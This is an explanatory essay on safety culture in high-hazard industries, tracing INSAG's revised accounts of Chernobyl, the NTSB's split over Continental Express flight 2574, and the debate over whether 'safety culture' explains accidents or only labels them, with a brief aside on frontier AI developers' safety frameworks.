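# Safety culture in high-hazard industries and in AI developers' safety commitments

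## Chernobyl and the origin of the term

Safety culture means the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The term comes from high-hazard industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, where a single accident can kill many people or do lasting damage. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Regulators, managers and accident investigators have since applied it in many other industries, and companies that develop advanced AI now use it too.

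INSAG took several attempts to define "safety culture". It published the four relevant reports between 1986 and 1992, and over that period it also revised much of its account of the Chernobyl accident. Understanding the revision requires some knowledge of the reactor.

### The accident

The Chernobyl power station stood about 130 km north of Kiev and had four RBMK reactors. This type existed only inside the Soviet Union, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. In an RBMK, water flows up through vertical tubes that hold the fuel, boils there and supplies steam to the turbines. Graphite blocks around the tubes keep the chain reaction going. Operators control the power by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core to slow the reaction or raising them to speed it up.

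On 25 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 was preparing a test. A station that loses its outside electricity supply must still pump water through the core, but its standby diesel generators take a little while to start. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine spinning down with its steam cut off could power the pumps in the meantime. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the crew had tried this the year before, but the turbine's power had run down too fast, and now there was a new voltage regulator to try. Those involved treated the test as an electrical matter. INSAG reported in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) that electrical specialists led the test and the station's safety group never formally approved the procedure.

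The grid controller then asked the station to keep supplying power, so the reactor ran at half power for hours longer than planned. Late that night the crew resumed the reduction, aiming for 700 to 1000 megawatts of heat, at most a third of full power. The power fell to 30 megawatts instead. The operators raised it to 200 megawatts, but only by pulling most of the control rods out of the core.

This left the reactor in a very unstable condition. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than liquid water, so in an RBMK more steam can mean a faster reaction, which makes more heat and therefore more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where the "voids" are the steam bubbles. Other effects in the fuel outweigh it at full power, but they did not in this reactor, which was running at low power with the rods out.

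At 01:23:04 on 26 April the crew shut off the steam to the turbine. The pumps it powered slowed, less water reached the core, more of it boiled, and the reactor's power began to rise. At 01:23:40 the shift foreman ordered an emergency shutdown (a "scram"), which sends all the rods into the core at once.

The shutdown should have stopped the reaction, but for the first moments it sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised, a column of water stood below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel before the absorber arrived to replace it. The rods also needed 18 seconds to travel all the way in. INSAG did not set out this "positive scram" until 1992, when the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7) called the effect probably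 decisive but not certain.

According to Soviet calculations, the reactor's power reached 100 times its full level within four seconds. The fuel broke into fragments, and the resulting burst of steam lifted the reactor's cover plate of at least 1000 tonnes and tore open every fuel channel. The graphite burned, and large releases of radioactive material continued for about nine days. INSAG-1 recorded 31 deaths by the time of writing, all among plant staff and emergency crews, and the evacuation of 135,000 people.

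### Operators' violations, and a new phrase

The design of the rods is missing from the 1986 account because the Soviet delegation did not mention it. At a meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, Soviet scientists presented their explanation to more than 500 experts from 62 countries. INSAG then had a week to write its report. The group found the explanation plausible and did not look for another, though it said it would be surprised if every detail turned out to be correct.

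INSAG's explanation focused mostly on the operators. It said they had run the reactor at a forbidden power level, pulled out too many control rods, switched off one automatic protection after another and continued the test when they should have stopped. INSAG called this a "series of wilful violations of procedure" and named errors and violations as the major factors. It also listed the positive void coefficient among the causes, judged the emergency shutdown too slow, and gave as its first lesson that designers should make plants as invulnerable as possible to operators' mistakes.

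INSAG introduced the phrase "safety culture" here without defining it. It traced the root cause to the "human element" and made three recommendations: better training, audits to prevent complacency, and constant awareness among staff of the possible effects of departing from procedure. It added that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture", which it described as a "reinforcement process" to go with "the necessary disciplinary measures". On its own, the passage is about getting plant staff to follow the rules. INSAG came closest to discussing attitudes elsewhere in the report, where it suggested that the trouble-free operation of Unit 4, the most successful RBMK in the country, had made staff and management overconfident.

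Two years later INSAG made safety culture a principle. The IAEA's *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants* (1988), or INSAG-3, called the concept "crucial". A revised edition, the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), keeps the 1988 text with minor changes and still states that an "established safety culture governs the actions and interactions of all individuals and organizations" in nuclear power. The principle appears alongside two other management principles, one giving the organisation that operates the plant ultimate responsibility for safety and the other requiring an independent regulator.

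INSAG explained the phrase as "personal dedication and accountability" on the part of everyone whose work affects plant safety, and said that this starts with senior management. The principle covers all organisations in the business, so it extends beyond the control room, which the 1986 passage did not.

The IAEA's 1989 article *Safety principles for nuclear power plants* reports that INSAG received over 56 sets of comments on the principles from 25 countries, and that safety culture was among the topics that drew many comments.

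### The definition of 1991

INSAG responded with a full report on the subject, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4. The foreword acknowledges that the earlier reports had left the term's meaning open and had given no guidance on how to assess safety culture. The report defines the term in one sentence, which INSAG said it had composed carefully.

- Safety culture is an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes". INSAG wanted both nouns. Attitudes are what people think and feel about safety, while characteristics include the structure of the organisation: who reports to whom, who has the authority, what money there is.
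- It exists "in organizations and individuals". A plant full of conscientious people under managers who reward only output does not qualify, and neither does an admirable policy that nobody on the night shift takes seriously.
- It establishes safety "as an overriding priority". INSAG spelled out elsewhere in the report what safety has to override, namely production and project schedules.
- The effect is that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". Attention is to be in proportion. A fault that could destroy the core deserves a shutdown, and a loose handrail does not.

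The last part of the definition is unusual because it identifies safety culture by its result. An organisation has a safety culture if, and only if, important safety issues get the attention they deserve. Checking this before an accident means looking for signs. INSAG accepted that qualities like dedication are intangible but argued that they have tangible effects, and it made it a main task to find ways of using those effects as tests. It also foresaw that readers of a general description of safety culture would reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions with which organisations could examine themselves.

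The rest of the report sets out requirements at three levels.

The *policy level* begins with the law. Governments are to give the regulator enough staff, money and power, and to protect it from interference. Inside a company, top management issues a statement to all staff that safety comes before production where the two conflict. It draws clear lines of authority, sets up an internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior managers, and employs enough experienced people to do the work without undue haste. It also brings in competent people from outside the normal chain of command to review its practices. INSAG wanted nuclear safety to be an important agenda item at board meetings.

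*Managers* turn this into working conditions. They define each person's responsibilities in enough detail to avoid gaps and overlaps, make sure people follow procedures, and train staff to understand what their mistakes could cause. They do not tie bonuses to output alone. According to the report, managers should treat mistakes mainly as something to learn from and encourage people to report their own. They should still discipline repeated deficiency and gross negligence, but in a way that does not lead others to hide mistakes.

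INSAG wanted *individuals* to have "a questioning attitude", take "a rigorous and prudent approach" and communicate. Before starting a task that affects safety, workers should ask whether they understand it, what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and whether they need help. They should also follow procedures, avoid shortcuts, stop and think when a problem arises, and report what they did, including anything unusual. INSAG called this part of the report especially important. But it also wrote that the key to an effective safety culture in individuals is the practices that shape their environment, and it made managers responsible for those practices.

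INSAG wrote these requirements in the present tense ("Adequate resources are devoted to safety"), so they are easy to misread as claims that every organisation already met them. INSAG explained that it was describing the circumstances it hoped to promote.

### What INSAG changed in 1992

Meanwhile, the 1986 account had proved inadequate. Analysts outside the Soviet Union could not reproduce the published power surge from the void coefficient alone, so they looked for another mechanism and identified the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. Two Soviet committees then produced detailed reports. One was a commission for the state safety inspectorate, led by N. A. Shteynberg, which finished its work in 1991. INSAG reprinted both reports as annexes to INSAG-7 and reviewed its earlier list of violations point by point.

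| Point at issue | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden by normal safety procedures | No such rule existed, though there should have been one; INSAG had relied on what Soviet experts told it |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | Operator's error | No operator error as such; cause unknown |
| Emergency core cooling switched off | Violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the crew had; no effect on the accident |
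| Automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines switched off | Key violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required it at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| Protection against low water level in the steam drums | Disabled, a serious violation | Still working at the lower of two settings; failing to reset it was a technical breach |
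| Eight coolant pumps running at once | Flow above approved limits, a violation | No document forbade running eight pumps; excessive flow in some of them did break the rules |
| Too few control rods left in the core | Violation, in spite of a clear warning from the computer | Still a violation, and more dangerous than INSAG had understood, but the operator probably did not know the figure |

The last row shows how much the account had changed. The number of rods' worth of absorption left in the core was crucial because the void coefficient grew stronger as that number fell. But the instruments for working it out were some 50 metres from the control console, and a calculation took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators thought the limit on this number was there to help them keep the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that it was needed to prevent an explosion.

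INSAG still faulted the operators. When they could not reach the power level the test procedure required, they changed the procedure on the spot and continued, with the reactor in a state that no independent safety body had examined. INSAG called this the most reprehensible thing they did and described their critical actions as "most ill judged".

The larger change was that the account now involved more people. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the positive scram in 1983. The chief design engineer for RBMK reactors told the other plants and promised to correct the design, but did not. The plants did not adopt the operating precautions he recommended either. People apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses in the reactor, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what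 had caused it.

Shteynberg's commission examined the reactor's design. It found that Unit 4 broke Soviet safety rules in force when it was designed, and that the designers' safety report did not list the breaches. Because the breaches were not officially acknowledged, nobody worked out how to compensate for them, and the operators' instructions could not match the reactor they were running. Until 1984, the body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The commission also cited psychologists who had compared the operators with staff at other Soviet plants and found them no better or worse.

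INSAG therefore broadened its criticism, attributing the accident to deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". It judged the deficiency to be at least as great in design and regulation as in operation. It also said that it had coined the term "safety culture" to mean the "safety regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant". That is a generous reading of the 1986 text, which presented safety culture, along with discipline, as a way to reinforce procedures.

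Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been the plant's deputy chief engineer, objected in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that INSAG's new version still had the behaviour of the coolant wrong. He said he had told the IAEA's director general so in 1987. INSAG was not sure what had started the surge, but argued that this hardly mattered because so many of the reactor's weaknesses could have caused it.

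INSAG broadened its diagnosis of poor safety culture even though much of the original evidence no longer held. In 1986 the evidence was that operators had broken rules. By 1992 INSAG accepted that one of those rules had never existed and that the crew had kept others, but it maintained the diagnosis. The clearest example is the emergency cooling. INSAG first counted switching it off as a violation, then agreed that the crew had permission, but still cited the hours without it as a sign of "an absence of safety culture". A sceptic may suspect that the term fits whatever an inquiry finds, which is close to the charge that it is a residual category, a label for whatever remains once the specified causes are listed. The control rods do give the term some substance, though. Designers had known for three years that a shutdown could briefly raise the power, and the issue plainly did not receive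 the attention its significance warranted. This is better evidence of poor safety culture, as INSAG defined the term in 1991, than most of what INSAG had in 1986.

By the time the IAEA published *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* in 1998, the term no longer depended on the accident. The states that joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety had declared their wish "to promote an effective nuclear safety culture". The agency's current guidance on radiation at work, in *Safety Culture*, requires employers to "promote and maintain safety culture".

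### Culture, climate and management system

People often use "safety culture" to mean both the culture itself and the safety management system, which is the formal set of written procedures, assigned responsibilities, training programmes and audits. In his foreword to the IAEA's *Key practical issues in strengthening safety culture* (2002), Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, called such systems essential and winning people's commitment equally important. INSAG had similarly written in 1991 that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. At Chernobyl, the management system required the chief engineer to approve any disconnection of the emergency cooling, and he did. The reactor then ran at half power for about 11 hours without that protection, longer than the test required, which reflects the plant's safety culture rather than its management system.

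Safety culture overlaps with management systems. Much of INSAG-4's material on the policy and management levels would also fit a description of a management system, and INSAG counted good practices as an essential component of safety culture. The IAEA noted in 1998 that some countries tried to improve safety culture through the behavioural sciences and others through quality management, and it recommended a balance of the two.

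Safety climate is what staff say about safety at one moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. Safety culture lasts longer. The IAEA wrote that its attitudes should be "commonly held and relatively stable", whereas questionnaire answers can shift after a bad week or a change of manager. Those answers can also mislead. The crew at Unit 4 had the best record of any RBMK and might well have given reassuring answers if surveyed in early April 1986. Work on both ideas began before Chernobyl. The sociologist Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters build up over years while organisations overlook the warnings, and the psychologist Dov Zohar published a questionnaire study of safety climate in Israeli factories in 1980.

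A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier safety framework is such a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In nuclear terms, the framework is part of the management system.

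## Culture as an explanation of accidents, and the charge that it is a residual category

INSAG coined "safety culture" to explain an accident, and investigators in other industries soon used it for the same purpose. British public inquiries used the term in their reports on the King's Cross underground fire, the Clapham Junction rail crash and the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform. Safety culture is now a standard explanation for accidents, alongside technical failure and human error, as Henriqson and colleagues (2014) observe in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*. The sociologist Susan Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, counted more than 2,250 articles on it in newspapers, magazines and journals between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 references in the decade before.

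Critics doubt that the term "safety culture" explains anything when investigators use it to account for accidents. They suspect that it only labels whatever the investigators could not otherwise explain.

### From many failures to one cause

High-hazard industries use several safeguards so that no single mistake is enough to cause a disaster. When a disaster does happen, investigators usually find that several safeguards failed together. This would be unlikely if the safeguards were independent, so investigators look for a common cause. The organisation's culture is a natural candidate because it affects everyone who works there.

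An invented example shows how strong this reasoning can be. Suppose an aircraft hangar has five safeguards, each of which fails on one night in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail together on one night in 100,000. In a second hangar, something makes each safeguard fail half the time, so all five fail together on one night in 32, about 3,000 times as often. An investigator who finds five failed safeguards has good reason to suspect a hangar of the second kind, unless such hangars are extremely rare. If they make up one hangar in 100, they account for about 97 per cent of the nights when all five safeguards fail. If they make up only one in 10,000, they account for about 24 per cent, and coincidence is the more likely explanation.

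At best, the argument shows that the failures had some common factor, which could be a staff shortage, a merger or a muddled chain of command. The safeguards may also depend on each other, in which case one event can disable several of them and five failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Both problems arise with Continental Express flight 2574, where the investigators disagreed about how far to take the argument.

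### Flight 2574

On the morning of 11 September 1991, an Embraer 120, a small turboprop airliner, broke up in the air near Eagle Lake, Texas, on its way from Laredo to Houston. All 14 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992).

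The horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps an aircraft level, sat on top of the Embraer's tail fin, about 20 feet above the ground. Rubber strips called deice boots covered its front edges. An inspector had noticed pinholes in both boots in August, and the airline scheduled the boots' replacement for the night before the accident. To change a boot, mechanics must remove the whole front edge on that side, which is held on by about 47 screws along the top and about 47 along the bottom.

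The evening shift started the job early to help the night shift. Two mechanics worked on the right side. An inspector with an hour left on his shift volunteered to help, climbed onto the tail and took out the top screws on the right, then the top screws on the left. The night shift finished the right side, postponed work on the left boot to another night and sent the aircraft to the gate, unaware that half the screws on the left were missing.

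Several safeguards should have prevented this:

- Outgoing supervisors had to brief incoming ones. There were two evening supervisors, and the one in charge of this aircraft went home without briefing the night shift. A night supervisor asked the other, who was running a check on a different aircraft, whether anyone had started on the left side. He looked up at the tail and said no.
- Mechanics had to report unfinished work to their supervisor. One of them reported to the supervisor who was not in charge of the aircraft, and who told him to find a night-shift mechanic instead. The mechanic he found turned out not to be working on this aircraft. That man said he passed the message on, but his colleague did not remember receiving it.
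- Mechanics had to note unfinished work on the back of their work cards. The evening supervisor never handed out the cards, which were in a package for the night shift. A night supervisor later looked at the back of the card for the left boot, found it blank and released the aircraft.
- Inspectors kept a log of their own. The night inspector came in early and read it before his evening colleague had made his entry, which in any case said only that he had helped remove the boots.
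- The airline's manual required a separate inspection after any work on the stabilisers. Its managers and inspectors held that changing a boot did not count, so the night inspector gave the tail only a cursory look. He had been up there earlier to help with the right side, but the aircraft was standing outside in the dark by then and he did not see the empty holes on the left.

The aircraft flew to Laredo that morning without incident, although vibrations woke one passenger. On the return flight it descended at 260 knots, which was within its limits but well above the 216 knots it had reached on the way out. The load on the tail bent the loose front edge downwards and tore it off. Without the stabiliser's downward force, the nose dropped violently and the aircraft broke apart within seconds.

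### The majority and the dissent

The NTSB asked whether these were the lapses of a few individuals or a sign of something wrong with the company. It had several reasons to suspect the company. Mechanics, inspectors and supervisors from two shifts had departed from the manual, though they generally knew what it required. The people directly involved made up about 15 per cent of the hangar's workforce, and tests for alcohol and drugs found nothing. Investigators also found two earlier lapses on the same aircraft, neither of which contributed to the crash. In one, a mechanic had balanced a repaired control surface on homemade blocks because the approved equipment was apparently misplaced. In the other, an engine had exceeded its limits, and the airline had no record of the repeated checks that the manufacturer recommended.

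From this the NTSB concluded that management had not given the maintenance staff "an adequate safety orientation". But the majority officially found that the probable cause was the failure of maintenance and inspection staff to follow procedures. It listed management's failure to ensure that they did, and poor surveillance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), only as contributing factors.

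John Lauber, one of the four members who took part in the decision, dissented. He wanted to name two probable causes: management's failure "to establish a corporate culture which encouraged and enforced adherence" to approved procedures, and "the consequent string of failures" by the staff.

The important word here is "consequent". Lauber claimed that the staff failed because of what their managers had allowed, and that the managers' part was therefore a cause of the accident, not just a contributing factor. The phrase "corporate culture" is the least important difference, because the majority had already found much the same thing and called it a poor safety orientation.

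His best evidence concerned the organisation's structure. The manual provided for a lead mechanic and a lead inspector, but the airline had filled neither post. Lauber thought that this had blurred the lines of authority, and he called the resulting confused supervision the most direct cause. It helps to explain why messages kept going to the wrong people. However, the FAA's inspector did not consider the lack of a lead mechanic a breach of the manual, because the supervisors at this base did that job.

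Lauber also found it disturbing that senior maintenance staff regarded the front edge of a stabiliser as "non-structural", when its shape is critical to how the stabiliser works. He objected that the report left out that two senior managers had held maintenance positions at other airlines during periods of deficient practice there, though he admitted that he could not tell how relevant this was.

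Most of this concerns decisions by particular managers. The cultural claim is that the lapses were the "normal, accepted way of doing business" at the airline. To support that claim, one would want to know whether shifts usually briefed each other properly on other nights, but nobody found out. An FAA team inspected the airline's maintenance after the accident and reported very few deficiencies. The NTSB thought the inspection too narrow and suggested that a thorough review of earlier handover records might have revealed gaps. Lauber understood that the NTSB had cut short its examination of maintenance records to accommodate the FAA team.

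Without that evidence, other explanations remain possible. The airline had grown from about 45 aircraft to 101 in roughly two years through a merger and an acquisition, and had entered bankruptcy protection. Rapid growth could have caused the confused supervision regardless of anyone's attitude to safety. It also overloaded the FAA's inspector, who was the only one at the airline's headquarters for about a year.

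The safeguards were not fully independent either. When the evening supervisor kept the work cards, he disabled both the mechanics' written record and the night supervisor's later check of it. The airline had warned the evening inspector twice in August for careless work, which could indicate one weak employee, a company that enforced its standards, or a company that did not enforce them enough.

Lauber was probably right about management, since it is hard to believe that everyone involved that night happened to make mistakes at the same time. But his case would have been almost as strong without the word "culture", and the part that depended on the word had the least evidence.

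The choice between the two findings could still have had practical consequences. The NTSB addressed all four of its safety recommendations to the FAA and recommended no changes by the airline's executives. Lauber's wording would have implicated those executives more directly, although he proposed no recommendation of his own. Opinion at the agency later moved toward his view, and in 1997 it held a symposium on corporate culture and transport safety that attracted about 550 people. Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Shift Change Tragedy* credits flight 2574 with introducing the topic of safety culture.

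### The charge

The objection to explanations like Lauber's has four steps. Different critics supply them, and few of them make all four.

1. *Investigators infer the culture from the accident and then cite it as the cause.* Michael Baram and Markus Schoebel complained in a 2007 editorial in the journal Safety Science that investigators found it convenient to add up the contributing factors and conclude that the organisation had an inadequate safety culture. Teemu Reiman and Carl Rollenhagen (2017), in the handbook chapter *Safety Culture*, call blaming a weak safety culture "an easy response to problems".
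2. *The term has no agreed definition.* Frank Guldenmund reviewed the research in 2000 and found the concept "still ill-defined", with considerable confusion about its causes, content and consequences.
3. *No finding could count against it.* This extends a complaint by Reiman and Rollenhagen that theorists treat everything as a manifestation of culture. If every fact about an organisation expresses its culture, an investigator can always find some that fit.
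4. *It can excuse a bad design.* Rollenhagen asked in the title of a 2010 article whether a focus on safety culture could become "an excuse for not rethinking design of technology". An organisation with a poorly designed machine can always try to improve its staff's attitudes instead.

The charge is that safety culture is a residual category, a phrase the sociologist Talcott Parsons used in the 1930s for facts that a theory identifies only by what they are not. Critics of safety culture more often call it a "catch-all". Reiman and Pia Oedewald reported in 2007 that academic organisational researchers saw it as a "catch-all concept" for psychological and human-factors issues. Reiman and Rollenhagen later wrote that it had in some cases become a catch-all category, as "human error" used to be. For this comparison they cite, among others, Sue Cox and Rhona Flin, who asked in the title of a 1998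 article whether safety culture was a "philosopher's stone or man of straw". The debate has continued since, and Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, distinguishes two waves of it.

The comparison with human error is apt. Investigators who found nothing wrong with a machine used to blame the operator and stop there, and they can now do the same with culture when they find nothing unusual about the operators.

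Explaining an accident by a culture inferred from it is circular only if there is no other evidence of that culture. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection, because an infection has other signs that the doctor can check. On flight 2574, the NTSB came close to circular reasoning when it spoke of the "lax attitude" of the hangar staff, because its evidence for the attitude was largely the lapses themselves.

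The lack of a definition is a more serious problem, because what the term can explain depends on what it means. In 1993 the UK's Health and Safety Commission defined safety culture to include people's "patterns of behaviour". On that definition, a habit of skipping handovers is part of the culture. The culture can then explain why a particular supervisor skipped one on 10 September, but not why the habit exists. The sociologist Stian Antonsen uses the word only for values and attitudes. Culture can then be a cause of the habit, but an investigator needs evidence of those attitudes beyond the habit itself. Writers who move between the two meanings can seem to have explained the habit when they have only described it.

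In 2012 the cargo vessel Delta Mariner struck a highway bridge in Kentucky. *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) reports the NTSB's findings that the company had done more than the rules required and that audits of the ship's safety management had found only minor things to improve. The investigators concluded that this good record had made the company complacent. That may well be true, and people do relax after long success. INSAG likewise suspected that Unit 4's good record had made the Chernobyl staff overconfident. But if investigators treat a bad record as evidence of poor safety culture and a good record as evidence of complacency, they cannot use the record alone to tell which kind of company they are looking at.

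The danger in the fourth step is real. In 1986 INSAG blamed the "human element" without knowing about the control rods. In an earlier article, Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011) warned that separating human factors too sharply from technical ones makes it harder to see the system as a whole. Still, misuse of the term does not show that it is empty. A neglected design fault can itself be a sign of poor safety culture, and by 1992 INSAG was using the term to criticise the designers.

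It is also unclear how often official investigators use culture as a residual category. Strauch, who works at the NTSB, writes that investigations of operational accidents have rarely addressed safety culture directly. Much of the loose use of the term may come from commentators.

### National culture

The charge is strongest when the culture blamed is a whole country's. In 2012 Kiyoshi Kurokawa, chairman of the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, wrote that the disaster was "Made in Japan". He said its fundamental causes lay in the conventions of Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience", reluctance to question authority, "groupism" and "insularity". He added that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had been in the same positions.

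Reiman and Rollenhagen, who quote the passage, also describe a case that is evidence against it. The Onagawa nuclear plant was the closest to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake, but all three of its reactors shut down safely with only minor damage. Before construction, its owner, Tohoku Electric, had studied records of historical tsunamis. These suggested an average height of about 3 metres, but the company built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. Later studies raised the estimate to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, and the company improved the plant's protection accordingly. By Reiman and Rollenhagen's figures, the 2011 wave was 14.3 metres high at Onagawa and 13.1 metres at Fukushima.

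Japanese people built and ran both plants, so obedience and groupism cannot explain why one survived and the other did not. At most, these habits might have made the failure at Fukushima more likely. Kurokawa's remark that others would have done the same also implies that the managers and officials involved bear little responsibility.

Reiman and Rollenhagen attribute Onagawa's survival to a strong safety culture. This too is an explanation after the event, and the margin was only half a metre. But the decision about the site was made decades before the tsunami, so the evidence is stronger than a good outcome alone. It is unclear how much of this was shared culture, because one vice president, Yanosuke Hirai, has a large role in the account. He was adamant about protecting the plant against natural disasters.

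Aviation researchers have tested similar claims statistically. A 1993 Boeing study found that the share of accidents in which the crew was a causal factor varied about fivefold with the airline's home region. In 1998 the psychologists Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt compared airlines' accident rates with measures of national culture. They found that safety correlated with how readily people accept differences in power and with how far they put the individual before the group. Many readers concluded that pilots from Asia, Africa and South America were less safe than those from the United States and Europe.

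Helmreich and Merritt themselves rejected that conclusion, pointing out that accident rates depend on the whole aviation environment, including regulation and infrastructure. The Boeing study supports them, since it also found that non-Western airlines did no worse than Western ones on the same routes.

In *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a 2002 report for Boeing, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins and his colleagues Barbara Holder and R. Alejandro Pérez compared the major regions of the world on a measure of flight safety and on common measures of infrastructure. Flight safety correlated at 0.97 with the number of calories people eat per day. They explained the correlation by poverty, reasoning that a country too poor to produce and distribute enough food is also unlikely to afford modern radar, landing aids, runway lighting and weather forecasts.

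A correlation of 0.97 statistically accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation between regions, which leaves little for national culture to explain. But the world has few major regions, so the figure rests on few data points, and averages over large areas tend to correlate more strongly than the individual cases within them. Attitudes to authority may also vary with wealth, in which case such figures cannot separate their effects. The paper did not conclude that culture has no effect on how pilots behave. Its result is a reason for caution about any link between national culture and accidents, because almost anything that correlates with national wealth will also correlate with accidents.

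We could learn little about companies from evidence about nations in any case. The psychologist James Reason (1997) argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that national cultures grow mainly out of shared values and organisational cultures mainly out of shared practices. An airline can change its handover procedure in a month, but nobody can change a nation's attitude to authority that quickly, so an explanation whose remedy is to change that attitude gives the airline nothing to do.

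### Two replies

*Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) also provides the main defence of cultural explanations. Reason distinguishes individual accidents, in which a person or group is often both cause and victim, from organisational accidents, which have many causes at different levels of a company. Complex systems such as nuclear plants and airliners have many layers of defence, and Reason pictures each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese. Some holes come from errors and violations by front-line staff, and these open and close quickly. Others come from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

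Reason argues that because the defences are scattered throughout the organisation, only something equally widespread can weaken them all. He thinks this must be the culture: "Only culture can affect all the 'cheese slices'". A poor safety culture, he says, does this in three ways. It produces more mistakes and rule-breaking, because managers neglect working conditions and staff come to believe that production matters more than safety. It leads to longer-lasting holes in the defences, such as inadequate equipment or neglected emergency training. And it leaves people unwilling to repair weaknesses they already know about.

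Reason's "only" is too strong, because a budget cut, a merger or a shortage of staff can also reach every part of a company, as the rapid growth of Continental Express suggests. Reason might answer that a company with a good safety culture would notice that growth was weakening its defences and slow down. That is plausible, but it changes the claim to one about how the company responded, which needs its own evidence. His argument justifies investigating culture after an accident of this kind, but it does not show that culture was to blame in any particular case.

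The third of Reason's routes is the most useful because it suggests what evidence to look for. Reason writes that every complex system has weaknesses nobody has noticed, even where the safety culture is excellent. A poor culture differs in what people do about the weaknesses they have noticed. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers saw that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in their Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for not giving this the highest priority, but "there was always something else more pressing". This is better evidence of a poor culture than a bad result alone, because the managers had the information, knew it was serious and left it alone.

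Strauch's reply concedes much more. He argues that investigators cannot examine safety culture directly, and should not try. Questionnaires are unreliable after an accident because everyone is upset. Living among the workforce for a year or two, as an anthropologist might, takes longer than an investigation allows. He proposes that investigators first examine what the company did, and only then draw conclusions about its culture.

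The NTSB's investigation of a 2009 subway crash in Washington illustrates the four steps of his method. A train under automatic control hit a stationary one, killing nine people. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train and had signalled to the moving one that the line was clear.

Investigators begin with factors they can identify and assess. In this case, one such factor was a circuit that staff found failing six months before the crash. They replaced components two months before the crash, but the circuit was still inaccurate. They worked on it again six days before the crash, and it failed its checks again.

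The next step is to decide whether the errors are organisational. Strauch looks for cases where several people, acting in their official roles and under conditions the organisation created, unintentionally depart from what it expects. The repeated unsuccessful repairs qualify because no single technician's carelessness explains them.

Investigators then ask whether the errors would have occurred if the company had acted differently, and whether the accident would have occurred without the errors. If managers had ordered trains to slow down on that stretch of track, the collision might never have happened.

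Finally, they ask whether the company is responsible. It is if its managers acted against information they had, ignored something self-evident or failed to act when they should have. The transit authority had known since a near-collision about five years earlier that its track signals could fail. It had started a programme to replace them in stages, but it let trains run at normal speed over a circuit it knew was unreliable.

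Strauch turns to culture only at this point, concluding that many managers had come to tolerate malfunctions in the train control system. He thinks this describes the authority's safety culture better than a direct assessment could have. The conclusion goes beyond the individual errors because it predicts that staff would treat other alarms in the same way. The investigators did find that controllers had instructions that these alarms required no specific response.

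The case of Flight 2574 meets these standards less well. The missed handovers are easy to identify, and they involved several people doing their official jobs. The NTSB found that any one of four of them would most likely have prevented the accident by passing on what he knew. But in its report the NTSB mentions no earlier warning to senior managers that shifts were skipping handovers, and argues only that an effective quality assurance programme would have discovered the problem. So the airline's managers may have failed to look for the problem, which is a different fault from knowing about a danger and accepting it.

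### When a cultural explanation has content

Cultural explanations can escape the charge, but they need evidence from outside the accident, such as maintenance records from other nights, an earlier near miss, or a memo that nobody answered. Surveys from before the accident might also serve, if they measure the relevant aspects of the culture. An investigator who has evidence only from the accident can say that the company failed, but not that it habitually worked in a way that made failure likely.

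The explanation also has to name a shared practice or belief and say how it disabled the safeguards, and "poor safety culture" does neither. An explanation of the flight 2574 accident that does both is that supervisors in the hangar thought work cards were unimportant when a shift did only a small part of a job, so work that began early left no written trace. The evening supervisor gave roughly this reason for keeping the cards. If others thought as he did, the cards for other jobs that began early should also be blank, and anyone with access to the files could have checked. The explanation also makes the remedy fairly obvious.

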